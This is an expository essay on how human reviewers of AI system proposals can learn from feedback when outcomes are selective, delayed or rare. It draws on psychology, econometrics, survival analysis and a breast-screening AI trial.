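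This experiment is about case-by-case reliance, since the scores differed between recommendations, but the help came from the scores rather than from outcomes. Feedback would be most useful where the scores are misleading, because people could then learn to correct for them. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tests this with a task in which participants see only how confident an AI is, predict whether its answer is correct, and find out immediately. The AI is overconfident for one group, underconfident for another, and more likely to be right when it reports low confidence for a third. A fourth group sees ordinary scores. Someone who has learned only the AI's overall accuracy cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones in this task. The task is much simpler than reviewing proposals, though, because participants have a single clue and always learn the answer at once.

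Reviewers would usually have many clues to whether AI advice is right, and may rely on the wrong ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined teams that answered questions with the help of AI systems. The AI was more likely to be right when its explanation showed that it had understood the question and reasoned coherently, but people relied more on surface features, such as quotations. They also gave too much weight to an AI agreeing with them. Teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice overall, but 64.5% when one AI had endorsed their wrong answer.

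These findings are about how people judge individual answers, not what they learn from feedback. But an organisation that stored the AI's explanations could also check whether quotations in them are related to the AI's failures.

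## What can be learnt when rejected proposals leave no outcome?

In most of the experiments so far, people learned how every case turned out, but a reviewer at work learns the outcomes of only the proposals they approve. Psychologists call this selective feedback. Computer scientists call the resulting gap in the data the selective labels problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises because only some patients get the test that settles their diagnosis.

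In the earlier example, the log shows 30 failures among 930 approvals, but not that 50 of the 70 rejected proposals would have succeeded. A reviewer who trusts some kind of proposal too much will see the failures and can correct the mistake, but too much suspicion doesn't get corrected in the same way. Suppose a reviewer believes that changes to database settings fail 30% of the time, when the real figure is 1%, and so rejects them all. The log will never contain the successes that would show the belief to be wrong.

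### How poor judgement can look good

In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people have so much confidence in judgements that research has shown to be poor. Part of their answer was that people judge themselves by the results of what they chose to do. An employer sees how the people they hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. If most applicants are capable, most of those hired will do well, however the employer picked them.

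The same thing happens with AI proposals. Here are four ways of choosing 70 rejections from 1,000 proposals, 50 of which would fail:

| Who chooses the 70 rejections | Failures stopped | Approvals that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 50 | 100% |
| The original reviewer | 20 | 96.8% |
| Someone choosing at random | 3.5 on average | 95.0% |
| The worst possible reviewer | 0 | 94.6% |

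Even the worst possible reviewer, who approves every bad proposal and rejects 70 sound ones, sees nearly 95% of their approvals succeed. Without knowing the base rate, none of the four reviewers could tell from their own results how good they were.

Acting on a judgement can also make it come true. A waiter who gives better service to the customers they expect to tip well may get better tips for that reason alone. The waiter could test this by sometimes giving good service to unpromising customers and poor service to promising ones, but that might cost them money. Similarly, a reviewer who monitors the proposals they approve, and fixes small problems early, will see more of them succeed.

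### Do people allow for what they don't see?

Researchers disagree about how much harm selective feedback does. Elwin and colleagues (2007) found in *Constructivist Coding* that it did not impair people's decisions. They concluded that people reconstruct their experience from what they know about the task, rather than only recording the outcomes they see. Someone who rejects a proposal because it looks bad may therefore remember it as a failure, although nobody tried it.

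*Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) partly supports this idea. Some participants got feedback on every case, while others got selective feedback, only on cases where they had said yes. The share of cases that deserved a yes was 20%, 50% or 80%. After 300 practice cases, participants with full feedback did best by a small margin. When 20% of cases deserved a yes, those with selective feedback took longer to learn but eventually said yes about as often as the others. At 50% and 80%, they said yes less often. Simulations suggested they may have been too sure that the cases they turned down were bad.

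In our example, 95% of proposals deserve approval, so the 80% condition is the closest match. Its results suggest that reviewers who learn only from their approvals will reject somewhat too many proposals.

Economists have found much larger errors, in the opposite direction. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them more numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess, and participants knew this. In one task they saw 130, 130, 150 and 70. They could infer that the two missing numbers were below 100, and therefore about 70 each, so the best estimate was 103. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 120. The median answer was 110, compared with 103 in a group that saw a 70 in place of each missing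 number.

About half of the participants used a consistent method across tasks. Of these, 87% either made the full correction or ignored the missing numbers completely. Practising on six earlier tasks, with the true answer after each round, did not help. A short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers participants couldn't see cut the error by about half, which suggests that many had not thought of them. An organisation could easily add a similar reminder to a reviewer's monthly results, such as a note that the results leave out 70 rejected proposals.

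In the experiment in *Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018), participants overestimated how often a risky project was good, even after 100 rounds. In each round, they voted with two computers on whether to invest in the risky project or a safe one, and they learned whether the risky project was good only if the majority chose it. In one version, the computers always voted for the risky project when it was good and a third of the time when it was bad. The project was good in 25.6% of all rounds, but in 56.1% of the rounds where participants saw the result. At the end, participants estimated on average that it was good 48.4% of the time.

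The best strategy was to never vote for the risky project, because a participant's vote mattered only when the computers' votes differed, which happened only when the project was bad. Just three of the 66 participants explained this correctly.

### Whose decision hides the outcome?

These results conflict less than they seem to. With the feedback Stewart and colleagues studied, people's own decisions determined which outcomes they saw. If a reviewer approves 40 proposals of one kind and one fails, those 40 are a fair sample of the proposals that look that way to the reviewer. Outcomes are missing only for the kinds the reviewer rejects. In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, the computers had information that the participants lacked, so even the outcomes participants saw were misleading.

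Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) tested this difference in *Everyday econometricians*. In their game, a project succeeds if three ten-sided dice total at least 22. Each investor sees one die, along with the results of projects that earlier investors chose to back. Suppose your die shows 5. The real chance of success is 10%. But among projects where your die would have shown 5 and another investor backed the project because theirs showed 8 or more, 30% succeeded. Participants invested too often even though they knew how the game worked. The bias disappeared when investors' impressions of a project were highly correlated, so that they could recognise what had led the earlier investor to back it. It got worse when unbiased computer players replaced one in three of the players, because naive investors were then learning from more skilfully chosen projects.

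A new reviewer who studies an experienced colleague's approvals will find that nearly all of them succeeded, partly because the colleague rejected proposals with warning signs that the newcomer can't yet see. If the newcomer concludes that proposals of this kind are safe, they will approve the ones the colleague would have stopped. Reviewers can also be misled about their own approvals if an automatic test later blocks some of them and those cases drop out of the log.

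Even when outcomes are missing because of a reviewer's own decisions, the values filled in for them are only as accurate as the reviewer's expectations. The true failure rate is 5%, but our reviewer would conclude that it was 10% if they counted all 70 rejections as failures, or 3.2% if they ignored the rejections.

Three later experiments suggest that people differ in how they handle missing feedback. Many participants seemed to compare new cases with remembered ones, and most of these filled in the missing outcomes. Almost as many seemed to work from a general model of the task and adjust for the missing feedback. People relied more on remembered cases when they were less certain how the task was structured. Reviewers of a new AI system will often be similarly uncertain, and they will have little evidence for their guesses about rejected proposals.

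### Can statistics fill the gap?

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. Judging from these records alone, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 61%, if all of them would have.

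Lenders try to narrow the range with "reject inference", which uses data on accepted applicants to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. The simplest versions assume that accepted and rejected cases with the same recorded features are equally risky. This assumption often fails when a person makes the decision. For example, a reviewer might reject a software change because of a strange code comment that the log doesn't record. Approved changes that look the same in the log are then safer than the rejected one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation and, without further assumptions, obtains only a range of possible answers.

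More elaborate methods make other assumptions, which are just as hard to check. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a study of credit scoring, points out that accurately estimating how much such corrections help requires outcomes for applications the scorecard rejected. So the organisation needs some new information about its rejections.

### Carrying out a random share of the rejections

The most direct way to learn how rejected proposals would have turned out is to carry some of them out. Suppose the organisation carries out 7 of the 70 rejected proposals, chosen at random, and 2 fail. The best estimate is then that two sevenths of the 70, or 20, were bad. Adding the 30 known failures among the approved proposals gives an estimated 50 bad proposals in 1,000, a base rate of 5%.

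The estimate in this example is exactly right only by luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 48 bad proposals among the 70, so the reviewer may have stopped as few as 12% or as many as 62% of all failures. If 20 of the 70 are bad, there is an 8% chance that a random seven include none of them, which would make every rejection look like a mistake, and a 10% chance that they include four or more, which would suggest at least 40 bad proposals.

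The estimate would improve after a year of similar months, when the organisation would have carried out 84 rejected proposals. If 24 of them failed, the interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 39%. The reviewer had put the risk at 60% for each rejected proposal. Seven cases are too few to rule that out, but 84 would be enough, provided the AI system hasn't changed during the year.

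Whether an audit like this is worthwhile depends on how much the organisation loses from a failure. Suppose again that each success gains B. If a failure loses 40B, the organisation loses a net 75B on the seven trials, and the results don't change its decision. Rejecting makes sense when the risk of failure is above 2.4%, and even the low end of the interval, 4 failures in 70, is 5.7%. The 70 rejections were right as a group, although most of the proposals would have succeeded. If a failure loses only 4B, the net loss from the trials is 3B. The threshold rises to 20%, well inside the interval, so more trials could show that the reviewer should be approving these proposals.

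The audit also removes the incentive for reviewers to reject hard cases to protect their scores. If one in ten rejected proposals goes ahead at random and its score counts ten times, a rejected proposal has the same expected weight in the reviewer's total as an approved one. The organisation should select which rejected proposals go ahead only after the reviewer has decided and stated a probability.

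An organisation can select rejected proposals for trial at different rates. It might carry out one in ten of those where a failure would do little harm and one in fifty of the others. Each trial then represents ten rejections in the first group and fifty in the second. The organisation learns nothing from these trials about any group it excludes entirely.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) examines how long to keep experimenting when all cases have the same unknown chance of success. If future gains count for less than present ones, the best policy is lenient at first and stops accepting for good once the results look bad enough. If future gains count as much as present ones and decisions continue indefinitely, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting.

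For example, the reviewer in the earlier case thinks a new system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and so puts the risk at 5%. If a failure loses 40B, that risk is too high, so a reviewer who considers only the next proposal will reject it and every one after it. Approving 100 proposals would nearly always reveal which rate is correct, at an average loss of 105B. If the rate is 1%, every later approval gains 0.59B on average. On average, the later gains outweigh the trial's loss if about 400 more of these proposals are on the way, but not if there are only 100.

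These calculations assume that the organisation can tolerate the failures. At a failure rate of 29%, carrying out seven rejected proposals a month means about two extra failures a month. An organisation shouldn't use this method where one failure could injure someone, expose private data or cause irreversible damage. It should also exempt proposals that drew a specific and serious objection, for example that a change would delete customers' records. It has to make these exemptions before the draw, because dropping selected cases afterwards would make the sample less random.

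### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Organisations with several reviewers can learn something without carrying out anything that a reviewer has rejected. Economists have used this method to study judges, who differ in how readily they release defendants. Suppose the organisation assigns proposals at random, so that two reviewers each get 1,000 of the same kind:

| | Approved | Failed | Rejected |
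|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 930 | 30 | 70 |
| More lenient reviewer | 980 | 42 | 20 |

At least 42 of the lenient reviewer's 1,000 proposals were bad, and at most 62 if all 20 rejections were bad too. Because the proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, the original reviewer's batch should have about the same base rate. That reviewer's log alone puts the rate between 3% and 10%, but the comparison narrows it to between 4.2% and 6.2%, apart from random variation.

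If we also assume that the lenient reviewer would approve everything the stricter reviewer approves, we can estimate the failure rate among the proposals that only the stricter reviewer would reject. The lenient reviewer approved 50 more proposals and had 12 more failures, so that rate is about 24%. If each reviewer sometimes approves what the other would reject, the 24% doesn't describe any particular group of proposals.

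*Leniency Designs* (2025), a practical guide to the method, sets out two basic requirements. First, proposals must be assigned to reviewers at random, which rules out sending the difficult ones to the most experienced reviewer. Second, the choice of reviewer must affect the outcome only through the decision to approve or reject. If the lenient reviewer also repairs proposals before approving them, the repairs will lower their failure rate and make the disputed cases look safer than they are.

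The comparison needs a lot of data. With 1,000 proposals each, the difference of 12 failures has a 95% interval from about −4 to 28. It also can't show what would have happened to proposals that every reviewer rejects. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, regard the assumptions needed for an exact answer as too strong in practice, and work out ranges of possible answers for when those assumptions fail. They also describe an approach by De-Arteaga and colleagues that counts a case as bad if decision-makers consistently reject it. That could reinforce a mistaken suspicion that reviewers share, because their rejections would count as correct.

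### Checking rejections without carrying them out

When a trial is too dangerous, the organisation can ask someone else to examine the rejected proposals, preferably without telling them the first reviewer's verdict. It could also test a rejected software change in a copy of the system, where a failure harms nobody.

Events after a rejection sometimes give partial evidence of what would have happened if the proposal had been accepted. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes a way to follow the market after a trading program turns down a trade. The later price suggests whether the trade would have made money, but it is an imperfect guide because the trade itself could have moved the price.

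In medicine, an expert's opinion may be the only evidence of what would have happened. When doctors end life support after a cardiac arrest, for example, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore evaluates predictions separately for two groups of patients. For patients whose outcome is certain, it uses the usual accuracy measures. For the others, it compares the predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened, and treats those guesses as imperfect.

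An organisation should also keep the two kinds of evidence separate in its outcome record. A second reviewer who agrees with a rejection may share the first one's mistake, and some rejections are hard for anyone to judge. Peralta and colleagues, for example, could not classify a third of rejected software changes. The organisation can test second reviewers by mixing in approved proposals whose outcomes it already knows. But a reviewer who does well on those may do worse on the rejections, which are likely to include more of the difficult cases.

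## What happens when outcomes arrive late?

The outcomes of some approved proposals take months or years to appear. By then the reviewer may have forgotten the proposal, and the organisation may have replaced the AI system that made it. In the meantime, recent approvals look safer than they are, because some of their failures are still undiscovered.

### Forgetting what the feedback is about

In some tasks, a delay of a few seconds is enough to stop people learning. In *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003), people sorted images into two categories, either by a simple rule or by combining two features in a way that is hard to put into words. Feedback came either half a second after each answer or 2.5 to 10 seconds after it, according to *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural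 learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014). The longer delays made no difference to people who could use the simple rule. On the other task, people who had to wait showed no sign of learning, and more of them fell back on simple rules that didn't fit the task.

The harm from delay depends partly on what people see while they wait. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, found that delay hurt the harder task more than the simple one when a similar-looking image filled the gap, but not when a less similar, fixed pattern did. Delay also did less harm when feedback gave the correct category after a wrong answer. Even simple rules can be harder to learn with delayed feedback. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found that delay impaired rule learning when the task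 put heavy demands on working memory.

A more recent experiment resembles the way many organisations report results. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, gave some people feedback after every answer and others only after every six. The second group heard a high tone for each right answer and then a low tone for each wrong one, so they knew how many mistakes they had made but not which answers were wrong. These are the shares of correct answers in the last 100 of 600 trials, for several of the tasks:

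| Task | Feedback after each answer | Feedback after every six |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with one feature (dot patterns) | 85% | 84% |
| Rule with two features (dot patterns) | 76% | 72% |
| Rule with two features (lines) | 82% | 74% |
| Two features, hard to put into words (dot patterns) | 82% | 71% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The table probably understates the harm from delay in the other rows, because it leaves out people who had not learned the task by the end. In the last row, this excluded eight of the 24 people with deferred feedback but only two of the 20 with immediate feedback. Psychologists disagree about whether results like these show that the brain has two separate learning systems.

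A monthly report that 29 approvals succeeded and one failed has the same weakness as the tones. An organisation can avoid it by showing the reviewer the original proposal again with its outcome. Better still, the reviewer could rate the proposal again before seeing the outcome, which cuts the gap between judgement and feedback from months to seconds. This seems likely to help, though experiments with dots and lines can't show by how much.

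### Reacting before earlier results are in

Delay also causes trouble when people keep adjusting their decisions. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed a game in which players manage the supply of beer from a factory to a shop. Orders take at least four weeks to arrive. Customer demand rises once, from four cases a week to eight, and stays there. The 44 players ordered more as their stocks fell and kept ordering while earlier orders were still on the way. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and teams' costs averaged ten times those of a good ordering rule. Sterman estimated that players took account of only 34% of the beer they had already ordered. Most players blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves.

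A reviewer can make the same mistake with failures. Suppose an organisation approves 930 proposals a month, of which 30 eventually fail. Failures take six months on average to come to light, and about 15% of the hidden ones surface each month. The reviewer then improves and lets through only 15 failures a month. Three months later, about 24 failures a month are still surfacing, 18 of them from approvals made before the improvement. A reviewer who overlooks this delay may decide that the new approach isn't working and start rejecting many more proposals.

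Showing reviewers how many results are outstanding may not be enough. In Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), 49 people managed investment in a simulated economy with every relevant quantity on the screen, including undelivered orders. Their average score was 31 times worse than the best possible, and only four of them rebalanced supply and demand. But *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* criticises earlier experiments on such problems for not allowing for learning, so people might do better with practice.

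Experiments with simulated forest fires suggest that people handle a delay better when they can watch it happen. *Achieving what cannot be done* (Brehmer and Nählinder, 2004) summarises Brehmer's earlier work, in which people coped with the time fire crews took to travel but had considerable trouble when reports came back late. Even when people could see the delay, they did not learn to respond very precisely. In a new experiment, ten students sent an average of 3.2 crews to fires that needed one, and 4.2 to fires that needed four. A follow-up study, *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* (Brehmer and Elg), calls this kind of response "better safe than sorry". For a reviewer, it would mean rejecting more proposals of every kind.

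Experience doesn't necessarily help people learn from delayed outcomes. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, had managers and members of the public run a simulated service firm. Delay and uncertainty led people to stick with the strategy they had favoured at the start. Managers were more confident in their initial ideas, and so did worse than the public when those ideas didn't suit the task. An organisation could guard against both overreaction and stubbornness by deciding in advance when it will have enough results to reconsider its standards.

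### Why recent approvals look safe

If failures take six months on average to surface, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, the share visible t months after approval is

1 − e^(−t/6)

For a batch of 930 approvals with 30 eventual failures, the log would show:

| Months since approval | Share of failures visible | Failures in the log | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5 | 0.5% |
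| 3 | 39% | 12 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 63% | 19 | 2.0% |
| 12 | 86% | 26 | 2.8% |
| 24 | 98% | 29 | 3.2% |

The true failure rate is 3.2% throughout, but at three months it appears to be only 1.3%. An organisation with a threshold of 2.4% would conclude that these approvals were worthwhile as a group, when they actually lose money. A reviewer who had correctly put the average risk at about 3% would look far too pessimistic, and feedback based on the log would teach them to lower their estimates.

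The newest approvals always look best, so a chart of failures by month of approval will seem to show steady improvement even if nothing has changed. A new AI system will also look safer than the one it replaced. The easiest remedy is to compare batches of approvals at the same age, for example by counting only the failures that surfaced within three months of each approval. This comparison is fair as long as the organisation hasn't started finding failures faster or slower, although the rates will still be too low.

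### Estimating the failures still to come

Survival analysis uses incomplete cases without counting them as successes. The method comes from fields such as medicine, where a study may end while many patients are still alive. Suppose an organisation has two batches of 930 approvals, one six months old and the other a year old. Each had 19 failures in its first six months, and the older batch had seven more later. Dividing all 45 failures by all 1,860 approvals gives 2.4%, which is too low for a one-year failure rate because half the approvals have had only six months in which to fail.

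Survival analysis treats each period separately. In the first six months, 38 of 1,860 approvals failed. In the next six, seven of the 911 that remained in the older batch failed. The estimated chance of surviving the whole year is therefore

(1 − 38/1,860) × (1 − 7/911) = 97.2%

This gives a one-year failure rate of 2.8%, which matches the table. The method can't show what happens after a year, because none of the approvals is older than that.

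To estimate the final rate sooner, the organisation has to assume something about the delays. Online advertisers have the same problem. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, notes that purchases can come up to a month after the advertisement, and adds a second model to deal with the delay. *Display advertising* (2017) explains that the cases with no purchase so far are a mixture of those that will never lead to one and those where the purchase is still to come.

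The same model works for failures. Let p be the probability that an approval ever fails and m the average delay. The probability that no failure has appeared by age t is

(1 − p) + p·e^(−t/m)

The first term covers approvals that will never fail, and the second covers failures that are still hidden. A computer finds the values of p and m that best fit the whole log, and p can depend on features of the proposal. The model also updates the risk of each open case. An approval that started with a 3.2% risk of failing has a 2.0% risk after three months without trouble and a 0.4% risk after a year without trouble.

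The correction is imprecise when there are few failures. If 30 of the 930 approvals will eventually fail, usually between 7 and 17 of those failures will be visible after three months. Dividing by 39% then gives an estimated total of 18 to 43 failures.

The estimate will also be wrong if the assumed delay is wrong. The failures that have surfaced within three months are the quick ones, and in this example they took only 1.4 months on average. An analyst who used 1.4 months as the typical delay would conclude that 89% of the failures had already surfaced, and would expect 13 in total instead of 30. Batches that are several years old give a safer estimate of the delay, if the organisation has them.

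Even old batches mislead if different kinds of failure take different amounts of time to appear. A software change that crashes a program may do so within a day, while one that opens a security hole may go unnoticed for years. If a new AI system causes fewer crashes but more security holes, a correction based on the old mix of failures will make it look safer than it is.

Waiting longer gives better information, but about older decisions. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes the same trade-off in advertising, where companies want accurate results but need fresh data because customers' behaviour changes. An organisation could publish a corrected estimate for recent approvals and replace it with the real figure once those approvals are old enough.

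### When a new version replaces the AI

AI systems may change faster than their failures appear. If a new version arrives every four months and failures take six months on average to surface, only about 27% of a version's failures will be known when it is replaced. Reviewers will therefore have to start working with a new version before they have a good record of the old one.

Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens to people's knowledge of an AI when the AI changes. Participants completed 150 rounds with an AI's advice. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Teams did better after a compatible update, meaning one that introduced no new errors where the old version had been right. When the update did introduce such errors, they did worse, although the AI itself was more accurate.

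This invented example shows how a better AI can lead to worse results. A person has learned which 20 of every 100 cases the old version gets wrong. They correct any mistakes in those 20 and accept the rest.

| | Right answers from the AI | Mistakes in the 20 cases the person checks | Mistakes elsewhere | Right answers after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Compatible update | 85 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
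| Incompatible update | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90 |

Well-designed updates can cause this problem too. Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that training a system on more data could make it more accurate but surprisingly incompatible with the old one. They suggest penalising new errors during training, though this sacrifices some accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts this penalty to the individual user, and in its tests the benefit varied widely between users.

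People in the 2019 experiment learned an AI's weak spots in a simple game. Real systems fail in messier ways, so a reviewer of proposals may know less about the old version of an AI and lose less knowledge when it is replaced. The experiment was also about knowledge of the AI, whereas a reviewer can learn about the work itself. If changes to the payment system fail because the payment code is fragile, that lesson will probably apply to the next version of the AI too. The lesson may not apply if the changes failed because the old version often left out checks for negative amounts. An organisation should therefore record which version made each proposal and, where it can, the reason for each failure.

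An organization can sometimes test a new version of an AI system on old cases whose outcomes it knows. For example, a screening service can run new software on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses it has on record. This is harder when the AI writes code, because the new version will write different code for the same task, and the old outcome doesn't show whether that code would have failed.

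### Early substitutes for the outcome

Organisations that can't wait for the final outcome often use an earlier sign of it. For a software change, that might be a failed test, an error report or a decision to undo the change in the first week. These signs are useful if they correlate with later failures, which the organisation can check on older batches where it knows both the early signs and the final outcomes.

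However, an early sign misses slow failures, so reviewers may learn to prevent only failures that appear quickly. A reviewer whose monthly results depend on first-week errors has no reason to look for a security hole that might surface in two years. Similarly, Rahmandad and Gary found that longer delays led both managers and the public towards strategies with quick returns, even when other strategies were better. The link between the early sign and the final outcome can also weaken once people aim for the early sign, so the organisation should recheck that link from time to time.

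Another substitute is the opinion of other people. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, show how to score a forecast at once against a proxy, which is an estimate that stands in for the outcome. For a reviewer's rating, the proxy could be the average risk that a panel of experts gives the same proposal a week later. If the reviewer writes q and the panel says c, the quadratic version of the penalty is (q − c)². Suppose the panel's estimates vary but are right on average, so that they centre on the true risk p. The expected penalty is then

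(q − p)² + the variance of c

The reviewer can't affect the variance, so the best answer is the true risk, just as with the ordinary Brier score.

When there are few cases, a good panel can be more informative than the outcome. A proposal with a 3.2% risk either fails or doesn't, so its outcome has a variance of 0.031. If the panel's estimates typically miss the true risk by two percentage points, their variance is only 0.0004, and it takes far fewer cases to see which reviewer is more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues tested their method on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions.

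The method fails when the panel is wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose a reviewer notices an odd database command and correctly puts the risk at 30%, while the panel overlooks it and says 3%. The reviewer's penalty is 0.073, while a colleague who also missed the command and wrote 3% has a penalty of zero. If they were scored against the real outcome, the first reviewer's expected Brier score would be 0.21 and the colleague's 0.28, where lower is better. Panel scores therefore discourage reviewers from reporting what only they have seen, which may be their most valuable contribution. An organisation that uses a panel should replace panel scores with scores based on real outcomes as these arrive, and look for cases where a lone dissenter was right.

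### A late outcome in breast screening

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows how different early and late results can look. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

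The researchers could count the cancers found at screening fairly soon. Counting interval cancers took much longer, because these included any that appeared before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one. The last women joined in December 2022, and the results came out in January 2026.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
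| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more). The result still met the trial's main aim of showing that AI-supported screening did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

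The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the sizes of the two groups as 53,043 and 52,872. Combined with the rates in the table, these give about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and roughly 340 and 260 cancers found at screening. AI-supported screening therefore found about 80 more cancers, but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Assuming that every extra detection prevented an interval cancer would greatly overestimate the benefit.

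The higher sensitivity is not conclusive, because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening, including harmless ones that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If AI finds more of these, sensitivity rises even though the number of interval cancers stays the same.

The delay did not bias the comparison between the groups, because women joined both over the same period and the researchers followed them for the same length of time. But if a clinic introduced AI this year and compared its interval cancers with last year's, the AI would look better than it was, because the newest patients would have had less time to develop a cancer.

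## What can be learnt when failures are rare?

A reviewer learns little from even a complete and up-to-date record if it contains hardly any failures. In the earlier examples, about 30 of 930 approvals failed. With a good AI system and routine work, perhaps one in 1,000 might fail.

### What a clean record proves

If each approval fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n approvals is

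(1 − p)ⁿ

When the failure rate p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures is 90% over 100 approvals and 37% over 1,000. Most reviewers will therefore have no failures on record for their first few months, whether or not they read the proposals carefully.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this expression equal to 5% and solve for p:

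p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 approvals without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a reviewer's failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 approvals in a row without a failure, and a reviewer whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of achieving that.

Comparing two reviewers takes far more data. If their approvals fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the number of approvals needed from each is roughly

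n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1 and 2 in 1,000, n is about 23,500. At 930 approvals a month, that takes over two years, and the AI system will probably have changed by then. For rates of 3.2% and 6.4%, about 700 approvals each would be enough. Both comparisons need about 70 failures in total, which take longer to accumulate when failures are rare.

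A reviewer who is ten times worse than a colleague can be identified much sooner, after each has made about 1,100 approvals. So when failures are rare, outcome records can identify a disastrous reviewer, but not one who is only twice as bad as average.

### Why the Brier score barely moves

Suppose that ten out of 10,000 approvals fail. A reviewer who can't tell them apart and rates each at 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.000999. A more perceptive reviewer rates 100 of them at 5% and the other 9,900 at 0.05%, and five fail in each group. This reviewer has narrowed half of the failures down to 1% of the approvals, which would be very useful to know. Yet their Brier score is 0.000975, only 2.4% better. One extra failure through bad luck would change the score by four times as much.

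The score hardly moves because squaring makes small numbers tiny. Nearly all of the total comes from the failures, and each failure adds almost the same amount whether the reviewer had put its probability at 5% or close to zero. The logarithmic score is much more sensitive to such differences, and the perceptive reviewer does 21% better on it than the constant forecast.

| Stated risk of a proposal that fails | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
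|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | −3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.9 |
| 0.001% | 1.000 | −11.5 |

A success that a reviewer gave a 0.1% chance of failure lowers the logarithmic total by only 0.001. A failure given a 0.001% chance lowers it by about 11.5, as much as 11,500 of those successes. This large penalty is mostly fair, because a single failure at that rating is good evidence that the reviewer was overconfident. If a reviewer correctly rates 1,000 proposals at 0.001%, there is only a 1% chance that any of them fails.

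However, as in the earlier leaderboard example, an overconfident reviewer scores better than an honest colleague whenever nothing fails. With a true risk of 0.1%, nothing fails in 37% of batches of 1,000. An organisation should add up these scores over a long period before comparing reviewers.

### Learning that nothing goes wrong

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between learning about risks from descriptions and learning about them from experience. A drug leaflet describes the possible side effects, but someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive usually has only their own experience to go on. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience.

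In a 2003 experiment by Barron and Erev, people chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, but people took it 60% of the time. Approving a proposal without reading it is a similar gamble, since it saves a little effort almost every time and occasionally turns out very badly.

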